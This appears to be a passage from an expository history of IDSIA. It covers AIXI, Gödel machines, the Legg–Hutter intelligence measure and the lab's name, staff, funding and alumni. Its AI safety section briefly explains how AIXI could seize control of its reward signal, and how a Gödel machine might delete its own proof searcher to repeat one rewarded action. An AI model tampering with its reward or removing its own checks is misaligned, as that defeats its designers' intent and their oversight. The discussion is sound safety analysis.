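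AIXItl needs computing time of the order of t × 2^l per cycle, after a long initial search for the proofs. For programs of up to 300 bits, which is fewer than forty characters of ordinary text, 2^l is about 2 × 10^90, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. AIXItl shows that a computable agent with this guarantee exists, but it is no more practical than AIXI.

Cruder approximations of AIXI can run in practice, and *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) reported that one had learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Hutter wrote that this had silenced the criticism that universal AI was only a theory. It showed that one program could learn several different games from scratch, but the games were small, and the guarantees for AIXI do not apply to a program that considers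 only a narrow range of hypotheses.

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Schmidhuber also relied on proofs, but he let the machine rewrite any part of its own program, including the part that searches for proofs. A Gödel machine needs a proof before each rewrite, whereas his earlier success-story algorithm let a learner change itself first and checked the rewards afterwards. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and axioms describing its hardware, code, goal and any available knowledge of its environment. It must prove that switching now will bring a higher expected reward than keeping the present program and continuing to search. Continuing includes every better rewrite it might find later, which is why Schmidhuber could call an accepted change globally optimal, provided that the axioms are consistent. Some proofs may be easy, for instance that doubling the speed of a subroutine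 justifies a negligible delay. But most improvements to a learning program depend on how the world behaves, and proving that they help requires precise and correct axioms about the world, which people rarely have. The search also uses time that the machine could spend earning rewards. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 implies that some useful rewrites have no proof within the machine's axioms, and a machine with limited time will miss many others.

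### Measuring intelligence

In 2003 Hutter hired Shane Legg as a doctoral student and Jan Poland as a postdoctoral researcher to investigate AIXI, according to *Marcus' Artificial Intelligence Page*, by Hutter. Legg and Hutter turned the ranking of agents in the first AIXI paper into a numerical score. They started from an informal definition, that intelligence is the ability to do well in a wide range of environments, and expressed it as

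Υ(π) = Σ{μ} 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and Υ (upsilon) is its intelligence. The sum covers every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Simple environments therefore count for more than complex ones.

Suppose there are just two environments, with shortest programs of 3 and 5 bits and so weights of 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that earns the full reward in the more complex one and nothing in the other scores 1/32, or about 0.03. An agent that earns half the reward in each scores 5/64, or about 0.08. Hutter's *Marcus Hutter in the Press* quotes an August 2005 *New Scientist* article that makes the same point, saying that Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, would rank below a general learning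 program because it can do only one thing.

AIXI has the highest possible score, but more or less by construction, because its definition and the measure use the same weights.

A more serious objection is that the length of a program depends on the reference machine, which the theory doesn't specify. For example, a machine could act as a chess opponent whenever its program begins with a 1, and otherwise behave like a normal universal machine. On this machine, chess has a one-bit program and a weight of one half. If Deep Blue won every game, it would score at least 0.5, and no agent that always lost at chess could score higher. Legg recognised the difficulty in 2005, when he told *New Scientist* that AI researchers would first have to agree on how complex each environment was.

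The usual reply is that the choice of machine matters only up to a constant. One universal machine can run another's programs through a translator, so switching machines changes the length of the shortest program for any environment by at most the translator's length. People can also choose a plain machine with no chess built in. This reply works well for prediction, because the data gradually eliminate programs that predict wrongly, however much weight they had at first. It works much less well for the intelligence measure, because a constant of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of a million and no data come in to correct a poor choice.

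In 2012 Hutter described the measure as "formal, objective and non-anthropocentric", but three years later he and Leike concluded that it was entirely subjective. They showed that an unlucky choice of reference machine could make even AIXI behave very badly. They still thought AIXI might serve as a gold standard for AI, but only relative to a chosen machine. This seems right. The formula clearly states what general ability means, but the quality of its scores depends on the reference machine.

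### From ideal agents to AI safety

Legg finished his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, at the university in Lugano in 2008. In its closing pages he warned that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power if anything ever did, because by definition it could achieve a vast range of goals in a wide range of environments. He thought that careful preparation might avert a disaster and even bring about an age of unprecedented prosperity. His argument rests on the definition of intelligence and doesn't estimate how likely a disaster is. The Legg–Hutter measure is based on success at any goal, so a high score is no evidence that an agent's goals are good for people.

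In the first AIXI paper, in 2000, Hutter wrote that AI systems should be useful to humans, but that in general nobody knows in advance what they should maximise. AIXI maximises a reward signal. If it could take control of that signal, keeping it at its highest value would achieve this, whatever its designers had meant the reward to encourage. Schmidhuber described a related case in his paper on Gödel machines. If repeating one simple action as fast as possible brings the most reward, the machine might delete most of its own software, including its proof searcher.

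AIXI is useful to AI safety researchers because it removes one explanation for bad behaviour, that the system misunderstood its situation, as a real one may. AIXI makes the best possible use of its experience, given its weights, so any remaining problem must come from its goal or from the theory's assumptions. Hutter gave a talk on artificial superintelligence (ASI) called "ASI Safety via AIXI" in November 2024, listed in *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*.

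*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses universal AI as a theoretical upper limit. Hutter and Legg, both now at Google DeepMind, are among its fourteen authors. The paper places AI systems on a scale that runs from human-level ability through superintelligence, which it describes as more capable than large organisations of people, to universal AI. This limit gives a fixed point to a discussion that otherwise depends on uncertain forecasts, but it does not show how fast real systems will move along the scale. For that, the paper turns to trends in computing power, algorithms and investment. It also stresses that even a superintelligence would not be omnipotent.

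Researchers also study where the theory of AIXI breaks down. The formula treats the agent and its environment as separate, exchanging only actions, observations and rewards. A real AI system runs on a computer inside the world it is trying to predict, and that world may contain other systems like it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains why this is a problem for AIXI. AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a computer can at least approximate with estimates that rise towards the true value. AIXI's own behaviour cannot be approximated in this way. If the environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment is therefore not among the first one's hypotheses, and the guarantees that depend on its being there no longer apply. A safety argument based on AIXI alone thus leaves out the case where several powerful systems have to predict one another, which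 matters a great deal in practice.

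## The name "Swiss AI Lab" and the size and style of the group

Hutter called his employer simply IDSIA in *One PhD Student Position Available*, which advertised a post in universal AI with a deadline of the end of September 2002. In 2008 Schmidhuber was recruiting for "the Swiss AI lab IDSIA", and he still used a version of that name in 2026.

### How the name spread

Hutter's colleagues also used the plain acronym in those years, sometimes with the full English name, Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Both appear in *Position open on bioinformatics/data mining for functional genomics*, a 2003 advertisement issued jointly by IDSIA and IOSI, a cancer research institute in Bellinzona, and in Kwee, Hutter and Bertoni's *PhD Student Position in Statistics* (March 2006). Schmidhuber also used the acronym, signing as "Codirector IDSIA, Switzerland" in *fyi -- speech, Switzerland*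 (2004) and *fyi -- research positions & postgraduate funding, Switzerland* (2006).

The earliest firmly dated use of the new name is in Schmidhuber's mailing-list post of 22 July 2008. He wrote "lab" in lowercase, more as a description than a title. An undated biography in American Scientist has "the Swiss artificial intelligence laboratory IDSIA" and may be older, since it lists his Munich professorship (2004 to 2009) as current. The VideoLectures biography has "Swiss Artificial Intelligence Lab", and ALaRI's *Schmidhuber Jürgen*, a teaching profile for 2016/17, has "Swiss Institute for Artificial Intelligence". People seem to have been explaining an Italian acronym to foreigners, each in their own way.

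The short name was useful because few people abroad would have known who Dalle Molle was. The name also suggests a national laboratory, which IDSIA has never been. IDIAP, one of its sister institutes, is in the Swiss town of Martigny.

In November 2013, IDSIA advertised jobs at "the Swiss AI Lab IDSIA", now with capital letters (IDSIA, 2013). By early 2018, the name was also used outside Schmidhuber's field. "The Swiss AI Lab (IDSIA)" was looking for a postdoctoral researcher in probabilistic methods, with Alessio Benavoli as the contact.

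Nobody seems to have announced a formal change of name, and the two parent institutions still use the old one. SUPSI calls the institute the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence (IDSIA USI-SUPSI), and USI uses the Italian equivalent. Schmidhuber's biographies follow his usage. In 2026 the conference organiser DLD and the Italian institute AI4I introduced him as scientific director of "the Swiss AI Lab IDSIA", and the European Commission uses the same words with a comma before the acronym. *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (Schmidhuber, 2026) lists "Swiss AI Lab IDSIA" as one of his two affiliations. Vincent Herrmann, one of his doctoral students, also uses this name.

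### The Business Week ranking

For years IDSIA cited a magazine survey as evidence of its importance. According to Hutter, the "X-Lab Survey" in *Business Week* placed the institute fourth in "Computer Science – Biologically Inspired", after the Santa Fe Institute, Stanford and EPFL, and among the world's top ten in artificial intelligence. Schmidhuber dated the survey to 1997 and added that IDSIA was the smallest of the ten.

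These placings come from IDSIA's own accounts, but the first-round ballot survives in *Information Technology Laboratories* (Farber, 1997), an email that David Farber of the University of Pennsylvania sent to his mailing list. Otis Port, the magazine's technology editor, used a Delphi survey to find out which laboratories his reporters should visit for a special report on the future of computing. In a Delphi survey, experts vote in more than one round, and the first round shapes the next. Port distributed the ballot through ProfNet, a service that connects journalists with experts, and asked its members at research institutions to pass it to a senior researcher and a "bright young turk" in each of four fields.

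Voters marked the labs they thought were among the world's top five or top ten, both in the 1970s and at the time of the survey. In a third column, headed "X-Lab", they put an X beside the lab where they would most like to work if they were 35, had just won computing's highest honours and had an invitation from every lab on the list. Port planned to count the votes, shorten the lists, add any labs voters had written in, and send a new ballot to the same people.

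IDSIA was on none of the four printed lists. The three institutions that finished ahead of it were all among the 38 labs named on the list for artificial life and evolutionary computing. If Port kept to his plan, somebody must have written IDSIA in under "Other" for it to reach the second round. That is some evidence of the small Lugano institute's reputation, but the voter could have worked there, since the instructions didn't stop people from naming their own lab.

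It is also unclear what the ranking measured. IDSIA's name for it, the "X-Lab Survey", matches the heading of the third column, so the placings may show where researchers wanted to work rather than whose research they rated highest. The number of voters is unknown, and with so many labs to choose from, a few votes could have separated fourth place from tenth.

The VideoLectures biography says Schmidhuber "helped to transform" IDSIA into a top-ten lab. He had been there for about two years when the voting took place. Port's rules allowed neural networks to count as either AI or biologically inspired work, so his research could have earned votes in both categories, but Gambardella's artificial ants fitted the second at least as well. The survey is reasonable evidence that some specialists already respected IDSIA in 1997, but it does little to show that the lab was the fourth best in its field.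 Schmidhuber wrote in 2008 that IDSIA's most important work came later.

By 2013 IDSIA had dropped the survey and instead told applicants that its deep learning team had won nine important contests, more than any other research group in its area. This was a better advertisement than a poll of reputations because the contests had test data and published winners.

### How many people

In 2017 the technology publication Synced reported that the institute had around 50 researchers, including a dozen doctoral students. That figure is best taken as approximate, because Synced's *Canvassing Switzerland's AI Landscape* misstates the institute's affiliations, listing USI and the University of Lugano as if they were two universities. USI counted about eighty researchers in several groups in March 2021 and a total of 130 staff in September 2023. The 2023 figure probably includes administrators and technicians,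 which would make the growth since 2021 look larger than it was.

None of these numbers is for Schmidhuber's own group, and no headcount for it is available. Marco Zaffalon, another scientific director, led 30 full-time researchers on probabilistic machine learning, according to an interview with Switzerland Global Enterprise, so a large part of the institute had little to do with Schmidhuber's neural networks. USI's 2026 staff list has 34 doctoral students but doesn't identify their supervisors.

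The group's funding gives a rough idea of its size. Synced reported that Schmidhuber's team had received more than $12 million in academic funding since 2009, or about $1.5 million a year. At $100,000 a year per researcher, that would have paid for about fifteen people. The true number could be lower, because the total included a recent European Research Council grant, much of it for later years, and because robots are expensive. IDSIA's iCub, a child-sized humanoid, was worth about €250,000.

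The grants also influenced what the group worked on. USI's *Juergen Schmidhuber* lists at least seven projects that began in 2009. One continued the research on recurrent networks and another covered the theory and practice of reinforcement learning, but others were about robots that learn out of curiosity, robots with adjustable stiffness, and humanoids that learn social skills by watching people. Gambardella co-led another project, on filling in forms. The group depended on a steady supply of projects, and starting at least seven in one year meant a good deal of recruiting and reporting.

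### Pay and conditions

In a 2002 advertisement, Hutter offered a doctoral student about 35,000 Swiss francs a year for two years from April 2003, normally with an extension, and expected the thesis to take three to four years. The student would do no teaching, "just research for PhD degree", and IDSIA paid for travel to important conferences that accepted a student's paper. The official language was English, although the institute is in an Italian-speaking canton. He wanted someone with "excellent mathematical skills" who was no older than 35.

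Applicants could come from computer science, physics, mathematics or a related subject. Hutter included a list of his papers and encouraged readers to apply even if they found the papers incomprehensible, since they could start with books and survey articles. He later noted that the place was filled and that a limited budget had made him turn away several excellent candidates. He had also advertised a postdoctoral post. The subjects and dates match the two people he hired in 2003, Shane Legg and Jan Poland, so Legg very probably came to Lugano through these advertisements.

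Others besides Hutter offered similar conditions. In 2006 Kwee and colleagues offered about 33,000 francs for a doctorate in the statistics of cancer genetics, also in English and with no teaching. In 2008 Schmidhuber offered a postdoctoral researcher about 72,000 francs and a software developer about 62,000 to work on handwriting recognition with a Swiss company, Lifeware. A doctoral student therefore earned roughly half as much as a postdoc, but could spend almost all of the working day on research.

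Other jobs came with more obligations. A researcher position that IDSIA advertised in 2018 was split equally between basic research and projects with financial companies, and also involved looking for new funding. These duties reflected the institute's reliance on competitive grants and company contracts. By 2021, half of the institute's research dealt with real cases from industry and the market, according to USI (2021).

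Computing power was another attraction. In 2002 Hutter told applicants that the Swiss supercomputing centre was on a lower floor of the same building. In *ERC Grant*, Schmidhuber (2017) promised direct access to the fastest supercomputer in the Western world, with over 5,000 graphics processors. He planned to hire "numerous" doctoral students and postdocs in 2017 and 2018 but said he would take his time to find excellent people. He was still advertising positions in December 2019, when he arranged to interview candidates at a conference in Vancouver.

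The institute's leaders describe it as relaxed and independent. Gambardella said at the 2023 anniversary that its researchers had always worked "in full scientific autonomy". Andrea Rizzoli, the director since 2020, compared AI research to football, in which the young have fresher ideas and older people become coaches. USI reported that 77% of the institute's researchers were under 40 at the time. Independence suited Schmidhuber. His brother Christof told Bloomberg Businessweek that Jürgen "doesn't like to be bossed around", and recalled his trouble with his commanders during fifteen months in the West German army.

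Accounts from people who worked under him are much scarcer. Jan Koutnik, a Czech former postdoc, spoke to Synced in 2017 at NNAISENSE, the Lugano company that he, Schmidhuber and other former IDSIA researchers had founded. The company's atmosphere reminded the reporter of the lab. Koutnik liked living in Lugano and complained only about Swiss immigration policy, which he thought might be keeping talented people out. He was still in business with his former adviser, so his goodwill is weak evidence of how people who left on worse terms remember the group.

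### The chair in Munich

Schmidhuber headed CogBotLab, a cognitive robotics laboratory at TU Munich, until his professorship there ended in April 2009. In October 2006 he sent out a message inviting applications to IDSIA from professors, postdocs and doctoral students interested in subjects from recurrent networks to universal AI. In the same message he advertised a job in Munich on the sense of touch in machines. The Munich appointment may have helped lead to the robotics projects that started in Lugano in 2009, though he did not need a chair in Munich to win European grants.

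### Former members at DeepMind

The best-known alumni went to DeepMind, the London AI company that Legg co-founded. IDSIA says Legg was a doctoral student in Schmidhuber's group, to which Hutter also belonged. It says Daan Wierstra, DeepMind's fourth member, and several others also came from the group. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $500 million according to IDSIA, or $600 million according to Synced.

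IDSIA supplied some of DeepMind's first people, and Legg had studied general intelligence there. But neither IDSIA nor USI claims to have set up the company, so Synced goes too far in counting it among IDSIA's spin-offs. Synced also reports that Legg founded DeepMind in London partly because he, a New Zealander, had to leave Switzerland after graduating. In an interview that USI summarised in 2021, Rizzoli said that IDSIA relied on finding good people and that Legg showed what such people could do.

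### Saudi Arabia and Lugano

On 2 September 2021, KAUST in Saudi Arabia announced that Schmidhuber would direct its Artificial Intelligence Initiative from 1 October. The university expected AI to help analyse data from the country's giant construction projects and support its shift to cleaner energy. According to KAUST, he is now a professor of computer science there and co-chairs its Center of Excellence for Generative AI.

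Swiss records list Schmidhuber as a scientific director of IDSIA after his move to KAUST. USI's *Cesare Alippi appointed scientific director of IDSIA* (2023) named him and Zaffalon as the other two directors when Alippi became one in May 2023, and SUPSI still listed all three in 2026. KAUST's accounts, however, make it sound as if he had left Lugano. KAUST's appointment notice described him as "most recently" scientific director at IDSIA, and his research group's site at KAUST places the directorship before his move.

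KAUST dates Schmidhuber's USI professorship from 2009 to 2021, and USI now lists him as an adjunct professor. According to USI, he still leads a project in Lugano, begun in 2023, on AI that can explain its predictions about molecules. The technical note he issued in September 2026 has an IDSIA report number.

How he divides his time is harder to establish. FIAS (2026), a research institute in Frankfurt where he lectured in March, called him "Director of IDSIA", which is Rizzoli's title. On 24 September 2026 he also became chief scientific adviser to Sakana AI, a Tokyo company. According to its *The Next Frontier* (2026), he was to join the company's work on AI that improves itself and travel to Japan regularly, "alongside his current positions".
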